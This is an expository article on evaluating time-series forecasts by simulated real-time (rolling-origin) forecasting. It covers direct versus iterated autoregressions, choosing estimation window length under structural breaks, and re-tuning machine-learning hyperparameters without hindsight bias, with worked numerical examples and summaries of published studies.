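# Rolling-window forecast evaluation with re-tuned hyperparameters: simulating real-time forecasts and comparing them with an autoregressive benchmark

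## How a simulated real-time forecast works

A simulated real-time forecast predicts a past value using only earlier data. The researcher picks a past date, hides every later observation, fits a forecasting method to the remaining data, and compares the forecast with the value that followed. Repeating this at successive dates produces a series of forecast errors, and their average size estimates how far off the method would be if used now. Economists call this pseudo-out-of-sample forecasting, people in finance tend to call it backtesting, and elsewhere the usual name is rolling-origin evaluation.

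### Why a good fit is not enough

An easier test is to fit the method once to all the data and see how closely it tracks them. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, reviewed 93 articles and working papers on whether interest rates, share prices and other asset prices predict the economy, and found that researchers most often relied on in-sample tests of this kind. But a regression on the full sample uses coefficients that no forecaster could have had at the time. If the relation between predictor and outcome drifts, those coefficients describe an average over the whole period, which may be a poor guide at any given date.

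Stock and Watson use the "paper-bill spread" as a cautionary case. This is the gap between the interest rates on commercial paper (short-term company debt) and Treasury bills of the same maturity. Studies using data from about 1960 to the end of the 1980s found that it strongly predicted US output growth. In 1994, Mark Thoma and Jo Anna Gray showed that the spread had strong explanatory power in-sample but little predictive power in simulated forecasts over the 1980s. They attributed the good fit to special events, especially those of 1973–74. The spread also failed to rise sharply before the recession of 1990–91 and gave no useful warning of the 2001 recession. In their own tests on seven countries, Stock and Watson concluded that a statistically significant in-sample relation carried little or no information about whether an indicator had forecast reliably.

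*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) splits a forecast error into an approximation error (the chosen type of model cannot represent the true relation), an estimation error (the sample is too small to pin the model down) and an intrinsic error that nobody can remove. A more flexible model lowers the approximation error but usually raises the estimation error. In-sample fit reflects only the improvement, because adding a coefficient never makes a least-squares fit worse. With 130 predictors and a few hundred months of data, a regression can fit the past very closely and still forecast badly.

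### Terms and notation

Suppose the data cover T periods. The forecast origin, t, is the date when the forecast is made, using no information from after t. The horizon, h, is the number of periods from the origin to the end of the period forecast. The target, the quantity to forecast, can be the value in a single period. For example, *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) forecasts UK inflation in month t+h, for every h from 1 to 24. The target can also be a change over the whole horizon. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues forecast the average growth of US industrial production, Y, from t to t+h, which is (1/h) × ln[Y(t+h)/Y(t)].

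The estimation window is the set of observations used for fitting at one origin, and R is its length. The window may stay fixed, grow or slide forward. The test sample is the set of forecasts used in the final comparison of methods, and P is its size. If the first window covers periods 1 to R, the first origin is R and the last is T − h, so P = T − R − h + 1. At h = 1 this reduces to T = R + P. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, keep T = R + P at every horizon and so count P − h + 1 forecasts, which matters when reading formulas from that literature. They found no agreed rule for choosing the split, and published ratios of P to R ranged from 0.05 to 10.

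Parameters are the numbers that the fitting procedure calculates, such as regression coefficients. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before fitting starts, such as how many past values to include or how strongly to shrink the coefficients towards zero. Forecasters cannot choose the strength of a shrinkage penalty by in-sample fit, because the fit is always best with no penalty. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) explains that with no penalty the model can fit noise along with signal, while an infinite penalty removes the predictors and makes the forecast a historical constant. The useful values lie in between, and forecasters can find them either with a formula that penalizes complexity or by testing different values on data kept out of the fit.

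### The loop

At each origin t, from R to T − h, the researcher works through the same steps:

1. Cut the data at t and set aside everything later.
2. Transform what remains, for instance into growth rates or standardised units, with any means and scales calculated inside the window.
3. Tune: choose the hyperparameters from the window alone.
4. Fit the parameters with those hyperparameters.
5. Forecast: apply the fitted model to the predictors dated t, which gives a forecast f(t).
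6. Store the error, e(t) = y(t+h) − f(t).
7. Move on one period and start again from step 1.

After the last origin comes the average of the squared errors, the mean squared prediction error:

MSPE = (1/P) × [e(R)² + e(R+1)² + … + e(T−h)²]

Many economists call the MSPE the mean squared forecast error (MSFE). Squaring makes one error of 4 points count as much as sixteen errors of 1 point. An MSPE is hard to interpret alone, so published comparisons usually divide it by the MSPE of a simple benchmark.

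The simulation uses data from after the origin only at step 6, when the forecast is already fixed. A forecaster at date T wants to know the expected squared error of the next forecast, which can't be observed. Clark and McCracken present the MSPE as an estimate of it. How good the estimate is depends on how closely the future resembles the test period.

*The Quarter-Hour Effect* (2026), for example, forecasts returns on cryptocurrency futures with the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. At the start of each month, the researchers take the previous six months of data, fit the lasso on the earliest 80% with a range of penalties, and keep the penalty with the smallest squared error on the latest 20%. They then refit on the full six months with that penalty and forecast every quarter-hour mark of the coming month. Repeating this for the forty months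 from July 2021 to October 2024 gives about 117,000 forecasts per asset. Steps 3 and 4 happen once a month rather than at every forecast, a common way to save computation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues re-tune only every two years.

### Autoregressions, direct and iterated

The simplest serious forecasting model is the autoregression (AR), a regression of a series on its own past:

y(t+1) = a + b₁y(t) + b₂y(t−1) + … + bₚy(t−p+1) + error

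The autoregressive benchmark's only hyperparameter is the lag order p, the number of past values used as predictors. The fitted equation gives the one-period-ahead forecast in a single step. Forecasts for longer horizons can be computed in two ways.

An iterated forecast uses the one-period model repeatedly, feeding each forecast back in as if it were data. With one lag, a = 1, b₁ = 0.5 and a latest value of 4, the forecast for the next period is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The one after that is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, then 2.25, and later forecasts approach 2. A direct forecast skips the intermediate steps. The researcher regresses y(t+h) on y(t), y(t−1) and earlier values, with a separate regression for each horizon h.

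Iterating is more efficient if the one-period model is right, because it estimates the coefficients more precisely. But it can compound the mistake if the model is wrong, which makes the direct regression more robust. Theorists tended to favour direct forecasts, arguing that short autoregressions are rarely right. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested both methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, re-estimating the model at every origin. They either fixed the lag order at 4 or 12 or chose it each month with an information criterion, a formula that weighs fit against the number of lags (BIC tends to pick fewer lags than AIC). The table gives the direct forecast's MSPE divided by the iterated forecast's, averaged over the 170 series, so figures above 1 favour iterating.

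| Lag order | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| chosen by BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| chosen by AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

Iterated and direct forecasts differ little in accuracy up to a year ahead, but at two years iterated forecasts are more accurate under every lag rule. The exception is the 35 series for prices, wages and money, where direct forecasts with lags chosen by BIC had an average MSPE 14% lower at 6 and 12 months. Most of that advantage disappeared once the iterated model had enough lags. (Goulet Coulombe and colleagues cite this study as finding direct forecasts slightly better, but that is not its overall result.) In *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reached a compatible view from theory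 and simulation. They found that iterating does better when estimation error is the main worry, in small samples and at long horizons, and that direct forecasts may do better when the model's dynamics are wrong.

Machine-learning studies still nearly always forecast directly, because iterating a model with outside predictors means forecasting those predictors too. Chen and colleagues use 1,452 such predictors, which are statistics on the distribution of individual price changes, so they train a separate model for each of their 24 horizons.

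### One origin, month by month

It is easy to get the dates wrong in direct forecasting, so here is an example with one forecast origin. The data are monthly and start in January 1960, the origin is December 1989, and the target is growth over the following 12 months. The window then holds 30 years of data, or 360 months.

Each training pair joins one month's predictors to growth over the following 12 months. For example, the predictors of January 1960 go with growth up to January 1961. The last usable pair joins the predictors of December 1988 to growth up to December 1989, because growth up to any later month is not yet known at the origin. The 12-month horizon therefore leaves 348 pairs from the 360 months, and lagged predictors remove a few more at the start of the sample. The researcher fits the model on these pairs and then applies it to the predictors of December 1989 to forecast growth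 up to December 1990.

Formulas in the literature use the same cut-off. The sums in Clark and McCracken stop at predictors dated t − h, and Marcellino and colleagues specify that the last observation in the direct regression has a target ending at t. An easy mistake is to pair predictors with targets across the whole dataset and then keep every row whose predictors are dated December 1989 or earlier. This includes 12 rows too many, and the last of them contains the value to be forecast.

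Two conventions affect the count. The calendar above assumes that the December 1989 figures are available at the origin. Chen and colleagues state the same assumption, dating each forecast after that month's releases. They also fix the number of pairs, at up to 120, instead of the number of months. A model for horizon h is always trained on predictors at least h periods old. At a horizon of 24 months, their newest training predictors are therefore two years old and, with all 120 pairs, their oldest are nearly twelve, before counting lags.

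When the origin moves from December 1989 to January 1990, the target period moves from January–December 1990 to February 1990–January 1991, so the two targets share eleven of their twelve months. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a month included in the targets for the twelve origins from August 1989 to July 1990. A forecaster who failed to foresee the invasion's effect on growth that month therefore repeated the same error in all twelve forecasts.

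Errors from neighbouring origins are therefore strongly correlated even with the best possible method. If each 12-month error were the sum of twelve independent and equally variable monthly surprises, errors one month apart would have a correlation of 11/12, or about 0.92, and the correlation would reach zero only at a gap of twelve months. Errors for a single-month target are correlated too, because neighbouring forecasts still miss most of the same intervening shocks. There can thus be much less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues evaluate 456 months at each horizon, from 1980 to 2017, but that period contains only 19 separate 24-month stretches. The data used for fitting overlap in the same way, and the 348 training pairs above contain 29 non-overlapping years.

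### Real forecasts and single splits

A simulated forecast is weaker evidence than a real one because it is made with hindsight about which methods are worth trying. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson distinguish simulations on today's data, simulations on the data as they stood at each forecast origin (statistical agencies revise many series), and real forecasts made and recorded at the time, such as survey responses.

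The 1990 recession shows how much hindsight can matter. In 1989 the economist Campbell Harvey used the yield curve, the pattern of interest rates on short and long loans, to forecast "a slowing of economic growth, but not zero or negative growth" through the third quarter of 1990. The economy peaked in July 1990 and went into recession. Later researchers fitted models in which the yield curve seemed to give advance warning, but, as Stock and Watson point out, they had estimated the parameters on samples that included the recession. Even then, the highest recession probabilities in two of those models were 25% and 20%. Cutting the sample at each forecast origin would have fixed the problem with the parameters, but the researchers would still have known that a recession came.

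The loop also differs from a single train/test split, in which the researcher fits the model once on the early data and tests it on the rest. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) uses both a fixed design, with hyperparameters and weights estimated once and kept throughout the test, and a rolling design that repeats the tuning every day. The single split takes much less computation, but it tests one fitted model, whereas a working forecaster keeps updating. Its results may also depend heavily on where the split falls.

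*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) found a large gap between the two designs in forecasts of airborne particles at a monitoring station in Elche, Spain. The benchmark was persistence, which forecasts that the latest reading will continue. Gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones) were first trained on 2017–2022 and tested on 2023. Their error was 23% to 30% lower than that of persistence at every horizon from one to seven days. With monthly refitting over 2020–2023, their error was 19% higher than that of persistence at one day and only 7% to 14% lower at five to seven days. SARIMA, a seasonal extension of the autoregression, still beat persistence at all seven horizons, and it also beat the trees.

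The claim in the title is stronger than the experiment supports. The split tests only 2023 while the rolling exercise tests four years, so some of the gap may come from the years rather than the design. The early rolling forecasts also use about three years of patchy data, compared with six years for the split. None of the study's three experiments tests SARIMA under the single split, so there is no earlier ranking of the two models to reverse. The sign change at the one-day horizon is still a good reason to distrust a result from one test year.

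## Choosing the length of the estimation window

At each forecast origin, the researcher discards all later data and chooses how far back the estimation window extends. Older observations make the estimated coefficients more precise if the relation between the predictors and the target has stayed the same, but bias them towards outdated values if it has changed.

### Fixed, expanding and rolling windows

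A fixed window covers the same dates at every origin. The researcher estimates the coefficients once, say on 1960–1979, and uses them for every later forecast. This works only if the relation never changes and the first window is long enough to estimate it well. An expanding window, which economists often call recursive, always starts on the same date and adds each new observation. It also assumes a constant relation, since an observation from 1960 counts as much as last month's. A rolling window has a constant length R and drops its oldest observation whenever it adds a new one. It allows the relation to change, as long as the last R periods are a fair guide to the next few. Some papers use "fixed" for a rolling window of constant length, so readers need to check which design a paper uses.

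If a relation changes abruptly after 30 years of monthly data, 86% of the observations in an expanding window still predate the change five years later, and 75% do after ten years. In a ten-year rolling window, the shares are 50% and zero.

### How much old data to keep after a change

The simplest case is a series that equals a mean plus independent noise with variance s². The mean shifted by d exactly k periods ago, and the forecast for the next period is the average of the last R observations. If R is longer than k, the window holds k observations with the new mean and R − k with the old one, so the forecast has a bias of size d(1 − k/R). The noise in the average adds a variance of s²/R. Together with the noise in the next observation, this gives

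MSPE = s² + d²(1 − k/R)² + s²/R

No choice of window can change the first term. The other two are the excess MSPE, and a longer window raises the first of them and lowers the second. To find the best R, write u = 1/R, so that the excess is d²(1 − ku)² + s²u, and set its derivative to zero:

−2kd²(1 − ku) + s² = 0

Hence 1 − k/R = s²/(2kd²), which is the best share of old data in the window, and

R = k / (1 − s²/(2kd²))

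This solution requires 2kd² to exceed s². Otherwise the excess keeps falling as R grows, and the forecaster should use all the data. The table applies the formulas to a series with s² = 1, a shift 40 periods ago and 400 observations in total.

| Shift d | Best R | Excess MSPE, last 40 only | Excess MSPE, best R | Excess MSPE, all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.2 | 58 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
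| 0.5 | 42 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.205 |

After a large shift, the best window is only two observations longer than the period since the shift, and including those two barely reduces the MSPE. Using all 400 observations raises the total MSPE by about 18%. After a small shift, using all the observations is best, but dropping those from before the shift raises the MSPE by only 1.4%. With a single coefficient to estimate, a window that is too long can therefore raise the MSPE much more than one that is too short.

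The usual advice had been to estimate only on data after the last break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that this is often not optimal for regressions either. The best share of pre-break data is larger when the break is small, when it is recent, and when the noise was weaker before it than after. In the example with d = 0.2, the best share is 31% if the break left the noise variance unchanged and zero if the variance was twice as large before the break. Their proof assumes that the predictors are independent of the errors at all dates, which rules out autoregressions, so they used simulations for those. *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems* extends the finding to sets of series linked by a long-run relation.

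### Choosing the window from the data

Real forecasters know neither k nor d. Many simply pick a round number, and ten years is common for both monthly and quarterly data. Pesaran and Timmermann tested five alternatives:

- **Post-break:** estimate the date of the latest break with a statistical test and use only later data.
- **Trade-off:** estimate the size of the break as well, and work out the best share of older data from a formula like the one above.
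- **Cross-validation:** hold back the last 25% of the sample and try every starting date that leaves at least 10% for the first fit. Forecast the held-back observations one by one, and keep the starting date with the smallest MSPE.
- **Weighted average:** combine the forecasts from all those starting dates, with weights inversely proportional to their MSPE on the held-back data.
- **Pooling:** average the forecasts from all possible starting dates with equal weights.

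They simulated 5,000 samples of 100 observations, in which the target depends on its own previous value and on the previous value of one predictor. The table gives each method's MSPE divided by that of a forecast using the full sample. Only the first two methods test for a break.

| What changes | Post-break | Trade-off | Cross-validation | Weighted average | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
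| Autoregressive coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after observation 50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| The same fall after observation 75 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 after observation 50 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Standard deviation of the noise rises from 1 to 4 after observation 50 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Choosing the window from the data raises forecast error by 1% to 3% when nothing changes, and can lower it by more than a third when a coefficient changes a lot. No method is best in every case. Small breaks are hard to date, so methods that don't test for a break do better when the break is small. Cross-validation does badly when the break is recent, partly because of its settings. With 25 observations held back and a minimum window of 10, no candidate window can start after observation 65, so all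 of them include data from before a break at 75. The chosen windows averaged 55 observations, although only 25 observations came after the break. Holding back fewer observations would help here, but would also make the ranking of the windows noisier.

The trade-off method, which comes closest to the theory, never does better than the cruder post-break rule in this table. Even when the researchers supplied the true date of the fall after observation 50, the trade-off method's ratio was 0.610, against 0.603 for the post-break rule. The calculation for a shifting mean suggests that this may be because adding older data helps little after a large break, while after a small one the estimates of the break's date and size are too poor to exploit the gain.

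#### Gradual change

*Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) assumes that coefficients drift smoothly instead of jumping. With a window of R periods out of T available, estimation noise then adds a squared error of order 1/R, and drift inside the window adds one of order R²/T². The sum is smallest when R is proportional to T^(2/3), so with eight times as much data, the best window is four times as long. The constant of proportionality depends on the speed of the drift, which is unknown.

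Their solution is to compare each candidate forecast with a better-informed guess. Ideally, the forecaster would pick the R whose forecast is closest to the one that the true current coefficients would give. Inoue and colleagues replace the true coefficients with estimates from a local linear regression, which allows each coefficient a straight-line trend over a longer pilot window and takes its value at the end. The criterion is the squared gap between the two forecasts:

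[(coefficients from the last R periods − local linear coefficients) × current predictors]²

They prove that with enough data the substitution makes no difference. The proof requires smooth coefficient paths, errors that are unpredictable at the forecast origin, and no unit roots (a unit root makes a series wander without returning to a mean). It allows lagged values of the target and horizons beyond one period, which Pesaran and Timmermann's theory does not cover.

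In practice, Inoue and colleagues first test whether the coefficients are constant, and use the full sample if the test does not reject constancy. Otherwise they choose the pilot window by cross-validation and search for R between 1.5 and 4 times T^(2/3), which is 51 to 137 observations when T is 200. In simulations with 200 observations and a steadily rising mean, their method's MSPE was 0.31 times that of the full-sample forecast, compared with 0.35 for cross-validation and 0.43 for the post-break rule. (They report ratios of root mean squared errors, which are squared here to give MSPE ratios.) With 100 observations and a jump in the mean three-quarters of the way through, the post-break rule did better, at 0.27 against 0.36.

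They also forecast US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014, comparing their windows with a rolling window of 40 quarters. For output growth, their windows lowered the MSPE of a one-lag autoregression by about 10%. For inflation, they hardly lowered it at short horizons. They attribute the difference to coefficients that look unstable for output growth and stable for inflation. That can't be the whole explanation. Their procedure uses the full sample when it finds no instability, and the full sample should beat 40 quarters if the coefficients are constant.

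#### Weights instead of a cut-off

A rolling window gives every observation a weight of one or zero. Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of flexible rolling-window estimation and forecasting*, allow other weights. One option is to shrink an observation's weight by a constant factor each period as it ages. With a factor of 0.98 a month, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over 99 months, but old data fade out gradually. Another option is to weight recession months differently from other months, since past recessions may be the best guide to the current one. Pesaran and Timmermann similarly point out that early data can be more useful than recent data if one break moves a coefficient and a later break moves it back.

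Artemova and colleagues choose the weights by cross-validation, keeping those with the smallest average squared error over a series of simulated forecasts. Their method is meant for autoregressions, with or without other predictors, that are only approximately right. They show that if the model is exactly right, the estimates converge to the ordinary ones. In simulations, the weighting could improve autoregressive forecasts significantly. Giving past recessions more weight also improved forecasts of US industrial production during the 2007–09 recession. Those weights are harder to use in real time because the National Bureau of Economic Research announces the dates of US recessions many months late.

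Extra flexibility can also make forecasts less accurate. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) keeps the whole sample but gives each interval between breaks its own weight, which lowered the MSPE in its simulations. But when Inoue and colleagues tried the method on a model with a lagged target, one predictor and no breaks, its MSPE was twice that of the full-sample forecast.

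#### Factor models

Factor models condense many series into a few common components, called factors, and use them as predictors. The window length affects the forecast twice, because the researcher uses the window to estimate both the factors and their coefficients. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) adapts the criterion of Inoue and colleagues to factor models. For each window length R, the procedure extracts the factors from the last R periods, fits the forecasting regression and computes the forecast. It then picks the R whose forecast is closest to a pilot forecast that allows for linear drift in the coefficients and in the loadings (the strength of each series' link to the factors).

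With N series, the squared error has order 1/R + 1/N + R²/T², so a well-chosen window cannot make up for too few series. The theory assumes smooth change, a known and constant number of factors, and a window that is small relative to both the pilot window and N. Taken literally, the last condition would require a window shorter than eleven years for a dataset of 130 monthly series.

In Djogbenou's simulations with 100 series and 200 periods, the method's MSPE was about 0.30 times that of the full-sample forecast under smooth change and 0.20 times after a break. Treating the estimated factors as observed data raised these ratios to 0.42 and 0.26. With no change, both versions matched the full-sample forecast. The simulated changes were very large, with the factor's coefficient tripling and the intercept rising from 1 to 5. The paper does not test the method on real data, where its advantage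 over the full-sample forecast would probably be smaller.

### The case for each kind of window

The main argument for expanding windows is that flexible methods need data. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used them to reduce the variance of their more flexible models. They also cite evidence that there may be far fewer relevant breaks than economists once thought. Many apparent breaks may be changes in volatility, which are a poor reason to discard data. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, the full sample generally gave the best forecasts when only the noise variance changed.

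A rolling window limits the damage from a break even if the forecaster can't date it or doesn't know it happened, because the old data drop out after R periods. Rolling windows also suit the widely used test by Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White, whose limit theory requires a window of bounded length because the window counts as part of the forecasting method. This is a good reason to use a rolling window in a study built around that test, but it isn't evidence that rolling windows forecast better.

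The results for output growth and inflation suggest that the best window length varies by series. It also varies over time. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of forecasting returns on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. One is a ridge regression (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero) fitted on the latest 64 months, and the other is a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fitted on all the data so far. In each of the three recessions in that period, the ridge regression beat the forest for more than half of the industries.

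### One window for every method?

An autoregression with four lags and an intercept has five coefficients, while a method with outside predictors may have a hundred or more. For least squares with p independent, normally distributed predictors, estimation adds s²p/(R − p − 1) to the MSPE. With a ten-year window of monthly data, five coefficients add about 4% of the noise variance s², and 60 add about 100%. With a 40-year window, 60 coefficients add about 14%. A ten-year window can therefore be long enough for the autoregression and far too short for a method with many predictors. Penalties and factors ease the problem by reducing the effective number of coefficients, but this suppresses part of what the predictors could contribute.

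In Pesaran and Timmermann's general formula, the optimal share of pre-break data also depends on the number of predictors and is roughly proportional to it. In the earlier example with d = 0.5, the best window was 42 periods. If a break has the same effect on the forecast but the model has ten predictors, the best window is about 80 periods, and with 20 predictors it is the whole sample. Pesaran and Timmermann also suggest a minimum of two to three observations per coefficient, which for 130 predictors means 22 to 33 years of monthly data.

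Capponi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for nonlinear methods. In one example, the true relation is a straight line plus a small wave of height γ, and the slope of the line moves by η each period. A linear model can't fit the wave but needs little data, and its best window is of order η^(−1/2). A flexible model can fit the wave but needs a longer window, of order η^(−3/5). If η is 0.0001, the best windows, ignoring constants, are 100 periods for the linear model and about 250 for the flexible one. The errors are then of order γ² + 0.01 for the linear model and 0.025 for the flexible one, so the flexible model is worth using only if the wave is large enough. Comparing the models on the same window would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

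They therefore choose the model and the window together, through a series of pairwise comparisons on past data. In the test on industry portfolios, this raised the out-of-sample R² (the proportional reduction in squared error relative to a forecast of zero) by 14%, from about 0.043 for the best alternative with a constant window to 0.049. The MSPE fell by only 0.6%. The gain in R² was largest in the 1990 recession, when the R² was 0.027 against 0.009 for the shortest constant window. It nearly disappeared in 2008, when the R² was 0.041 against 0.039 for the best long window.

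If the aim is to find which method would have forecast best in practice, each should have its own window. If both use ten years because that suits the autoregression, the other method may do worse only because ten years is too short for it. But separate windows make the result harder to interpret, because a lower MSPE for the other method could come from its predictors or from the extra data. Also running both methods on a common window helps to separate these effects. The test dates must be the same in every case, so the first forecast origin must be late enough to allow for the longest window.

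Choosing a separate window for each method also gives the researcher more freedom to search, and reporting only the best of many windows would exaggerate a method's accuracy. It is fairer to give every method the same list of candidate windows and the same selection rule, applied at each forecast origin using only earlier data. Even then, one window per method may be too few. Inoue and colleagues warn that their criterion becomes less reliable with many predictors, because some coefficients may drift quickly while others stay constant, in which case no single R suits them all.

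## Re-selecting tuning parameters as time passes

Like the best window length, the best hyperparameters are unknown in advance and may change over time. A simulation of real-time forecasting therefore needs a rule for how often to re-select them and which data to use.

### A search inside each window

Tuning puts a second loop inside the loop over forecast origins. At each origin where the forecaster tunes, the steps are:

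1. List the candidate settings, such as 100 penalty strengths.
2. Fit the model with each candidate on part of the estimation window, and score its forecasts of the rest. (For simple models, an information criterion can score the fit to the whole window instead.)
3. Keep the candidate with the best score.
4. Refit the model on the whole window with that candidate.
5. Forecast the period after the origin.

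The refit in step 4 matters because the search may hold back the newest data. *The Quarter-Hour Effect* holds back the latest 20% of each six-month window, so without a refit, its forecasting models would not be trained on the latest five weeks.

With direct forecasts, each horizon needs its own search for tuning parameters. A target two years ahead is usually harder to predict than one a month ahead, and may need a stronger penalty.

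### What there is to tune

In *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021) forecast twelve UK economic series one to three months ahead, from January 2008 to autumn 2020. They re-estimated and re-tuned all their models every month, on an expanding window that starts in 1998. The table lists their tuning choices for six methods. The elastic net is a linear regression that mixes the lasso and ridge penalties.

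| Method | Chosen again every month | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | Number of lags | At most 6 lags |
| Factor model | Number of factors, their lags, and lags of the target | At most 8 factors and 6 lags |
| Elastic net | Penalty strength, and the mix of the two penalties (100 values) | 8 factors and 6 lags |
| Random forest | Nothing | 500 trees, at least 3 observations in each final group, one third of the predictors tried at each split |
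| Boosted trees | Number of trees, and the weight given to each | Depth of at most 10 splits |
| Neural network | Learning rate and penalty strength (two values each) | Two layers of 32 and 16 units |

Instead of tuning the random forest's settings, such as the share of predictors to try at each split, the researchers used standard values, because averaging hundreds of trees already limits overfitting. They also did not tune most of the neural network's design, because a few hundred months of data are too few to choose between many designs.

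### Tuning once and freezing the settings

The simplest policy is to tune once, before the test period starts. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* does this for monthly changes in the US unemployment rate. The researchers forecast 1980–1999 with many combinations of penalties and network designs, and kept the most accurate. They used those settings for every forecast from 2000 on, but re-estimated the coefficients each month. As they point out, the errors for 1980–1999 are not a fair test, because they picked the settings that made those errors small.

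Their results for one target show how hard it can be to pick the best settings. The target is the 95th percentile of the change in unemployment, a level that the actual change should exceed in only one month in twenty. Model complexity runs from 0 (a constant forecast) to 1 (no penalty). In 1980–1999, a complexity of 0.1 did best, with a loss 19.9% below that of a benchmark without predictors, compared with 19.6% for 0.2. From 2000 on, the loss was 17% below the benchmark's at 0.1 and 29% below it at 0.2. The standard errors of these last two figures are 8 and 13 percentage points, so the gap between them may be largely chance. Either way, a forecaster in 2000 had no good reason to prefer 0.2, so reporting the 29% would rely on data from the next two decades that the forecaster didn't have.

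Freezing the tuning parameters gives a fair test, but only of how well the settings chosen in 2000 worked afterwards. Someone who plans to re-tune regularly wants to know how well the whole procedure works, including the searches. Freezing also makes every test forecast depend on a single search, so one lucky or unlucky choice affects the entire comparison. And the 20 years of forecasts used for that search can no longer serve as a test.

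### Re-tuning as new data arrive

Researchers can instead repeat the search during the test period, using only the data available at each origin. Some do this at intervals, such as every two years in the earlier US study by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. Others do it at every refit. *The Quarter-Hour Effect* re-tunes its lasso penalty every month, trying values from 0.00001 to 0.1. When the researchers added 28 technical trading indicators to 12 past returns, the average out-of-sample R² for six cryptocurrencies rose from 2.5% to 3.4%. The extra predictors evidently did not harm the forecasts overall when the penalty was re-tuned, but this does not show whether a frozen penalty would have done worse.

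Frequent re-tuning is easier with quarter-hourly data because six months contain about 17,500 observations. The latest 20% provide about 3,500 observations on which to compare penalties, compared with 24 in a ten-year window of monthly data.

Re-tuning selects the penalty that worked best in the past, so it cannot prepare a model for a recession unlike those in the data. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues re-tuned every month during the COVID-19 recession, but for the housing component of UK retail prices, the MSPEs of their linear models with many predictors were more than ten times that of the autoregression. The only earlier recession in their data was in 2008–09, when economic activity and house prices collapsed together. The models therefore predicted a similar collapse in 2020, which did not happen.

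### Tuning on the test period

Some researchers run the whole simulation once for each candidate setting and report the setting with the smallest test error. Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state clearly that they did this in *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification*. They forecast the short-term volatility of five US stocks and funds from hourly prices. One method was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. For each asset, they tried nine versions, combining three network sizes with three sequence lengths. They ran each version with three random seeds and kept the one with the lowest average error over the test period.

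Each forecast in this design uses coefficients estimated only from past data. But at the first test origin, nobody could have known which of the nine versions would have the smallest error over the following months. The reported error is the lowest of nine estimates, so it tends to be too low. If the nine versions were equally accurate and their estimated MSPEs varied independently with a standard deviation of 2%, the lowest estimate would be about 3% too low on average. Similar networks tested on the same data make similar errors, which would reduce this bias.

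The LSTM's average MSPE was 0.265, 13% lower than the 0.305 of the best statistical model, a regression on the latest value and the averages of the last three and six observations. That lead seems too large to come from hindsight alone, but only a separate test period could show how much of it would remain without it.

The study's main finding is more reliable. Lian and colleagues also trained an LSTM to correct the regression's errors, and chose its version with the same hindsight. The combination's MSPE of 0.359 was still higher than that of the regression alone. Hindsight should have lowered the combination's MSPE, so a fair choice of settings would probably have made it even higher.

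#### An early example

Song and Bickel (2011), in *Large Vector Auto Regressions*, were early users of simulated forecast errors to choose penalties in a large macroeconomic model. Their model predicts each of 131 monthly US series from the past values of all of them. It has one penalty for a series' own lags and another for the lags of the other 130, and both are larger for older lags. The chosen penalties can indicate whether a series depends mainly on its own past or on the rest of the economy.

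They called their method a "rolling scheme". For each pair of penalties, they estimated the coefficients on the latest ten years of data, made a forecast, moved the window forward and repeated. They kept the pair with the lowest MSPE relative to a random walk with drift, which forecasts that a series will keep growing at its average rate. To save time, they searched a coarse grid first and then a finer one around the best values.

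Song and Bickel re-estimated only the coefficients as the window rolled. They chose the penalties to minimise errors over 1970–2003, the same period over which they reported accuracy. Their one-month forecasts of employment had an MSPE 0.33 times that of the random walk, compared with 0.46 for an earlier Bayesian model, but part of that advantage may come from hindsight. The method would be usable in real time if the forecaster chose the penalties again at each origin, using only the errors of forecasts whose targets were already known.

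### What re-tuning costs

Suppose a study has 312 monthly origins, 12 horizons and a grid of 100 candidates. It scores them with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the window into five parts and holds out each in turn, so each candidate needs five fits. Tuning at every origin then takes

312 × 12 × 100 × 5 = 1,872,000 fits.

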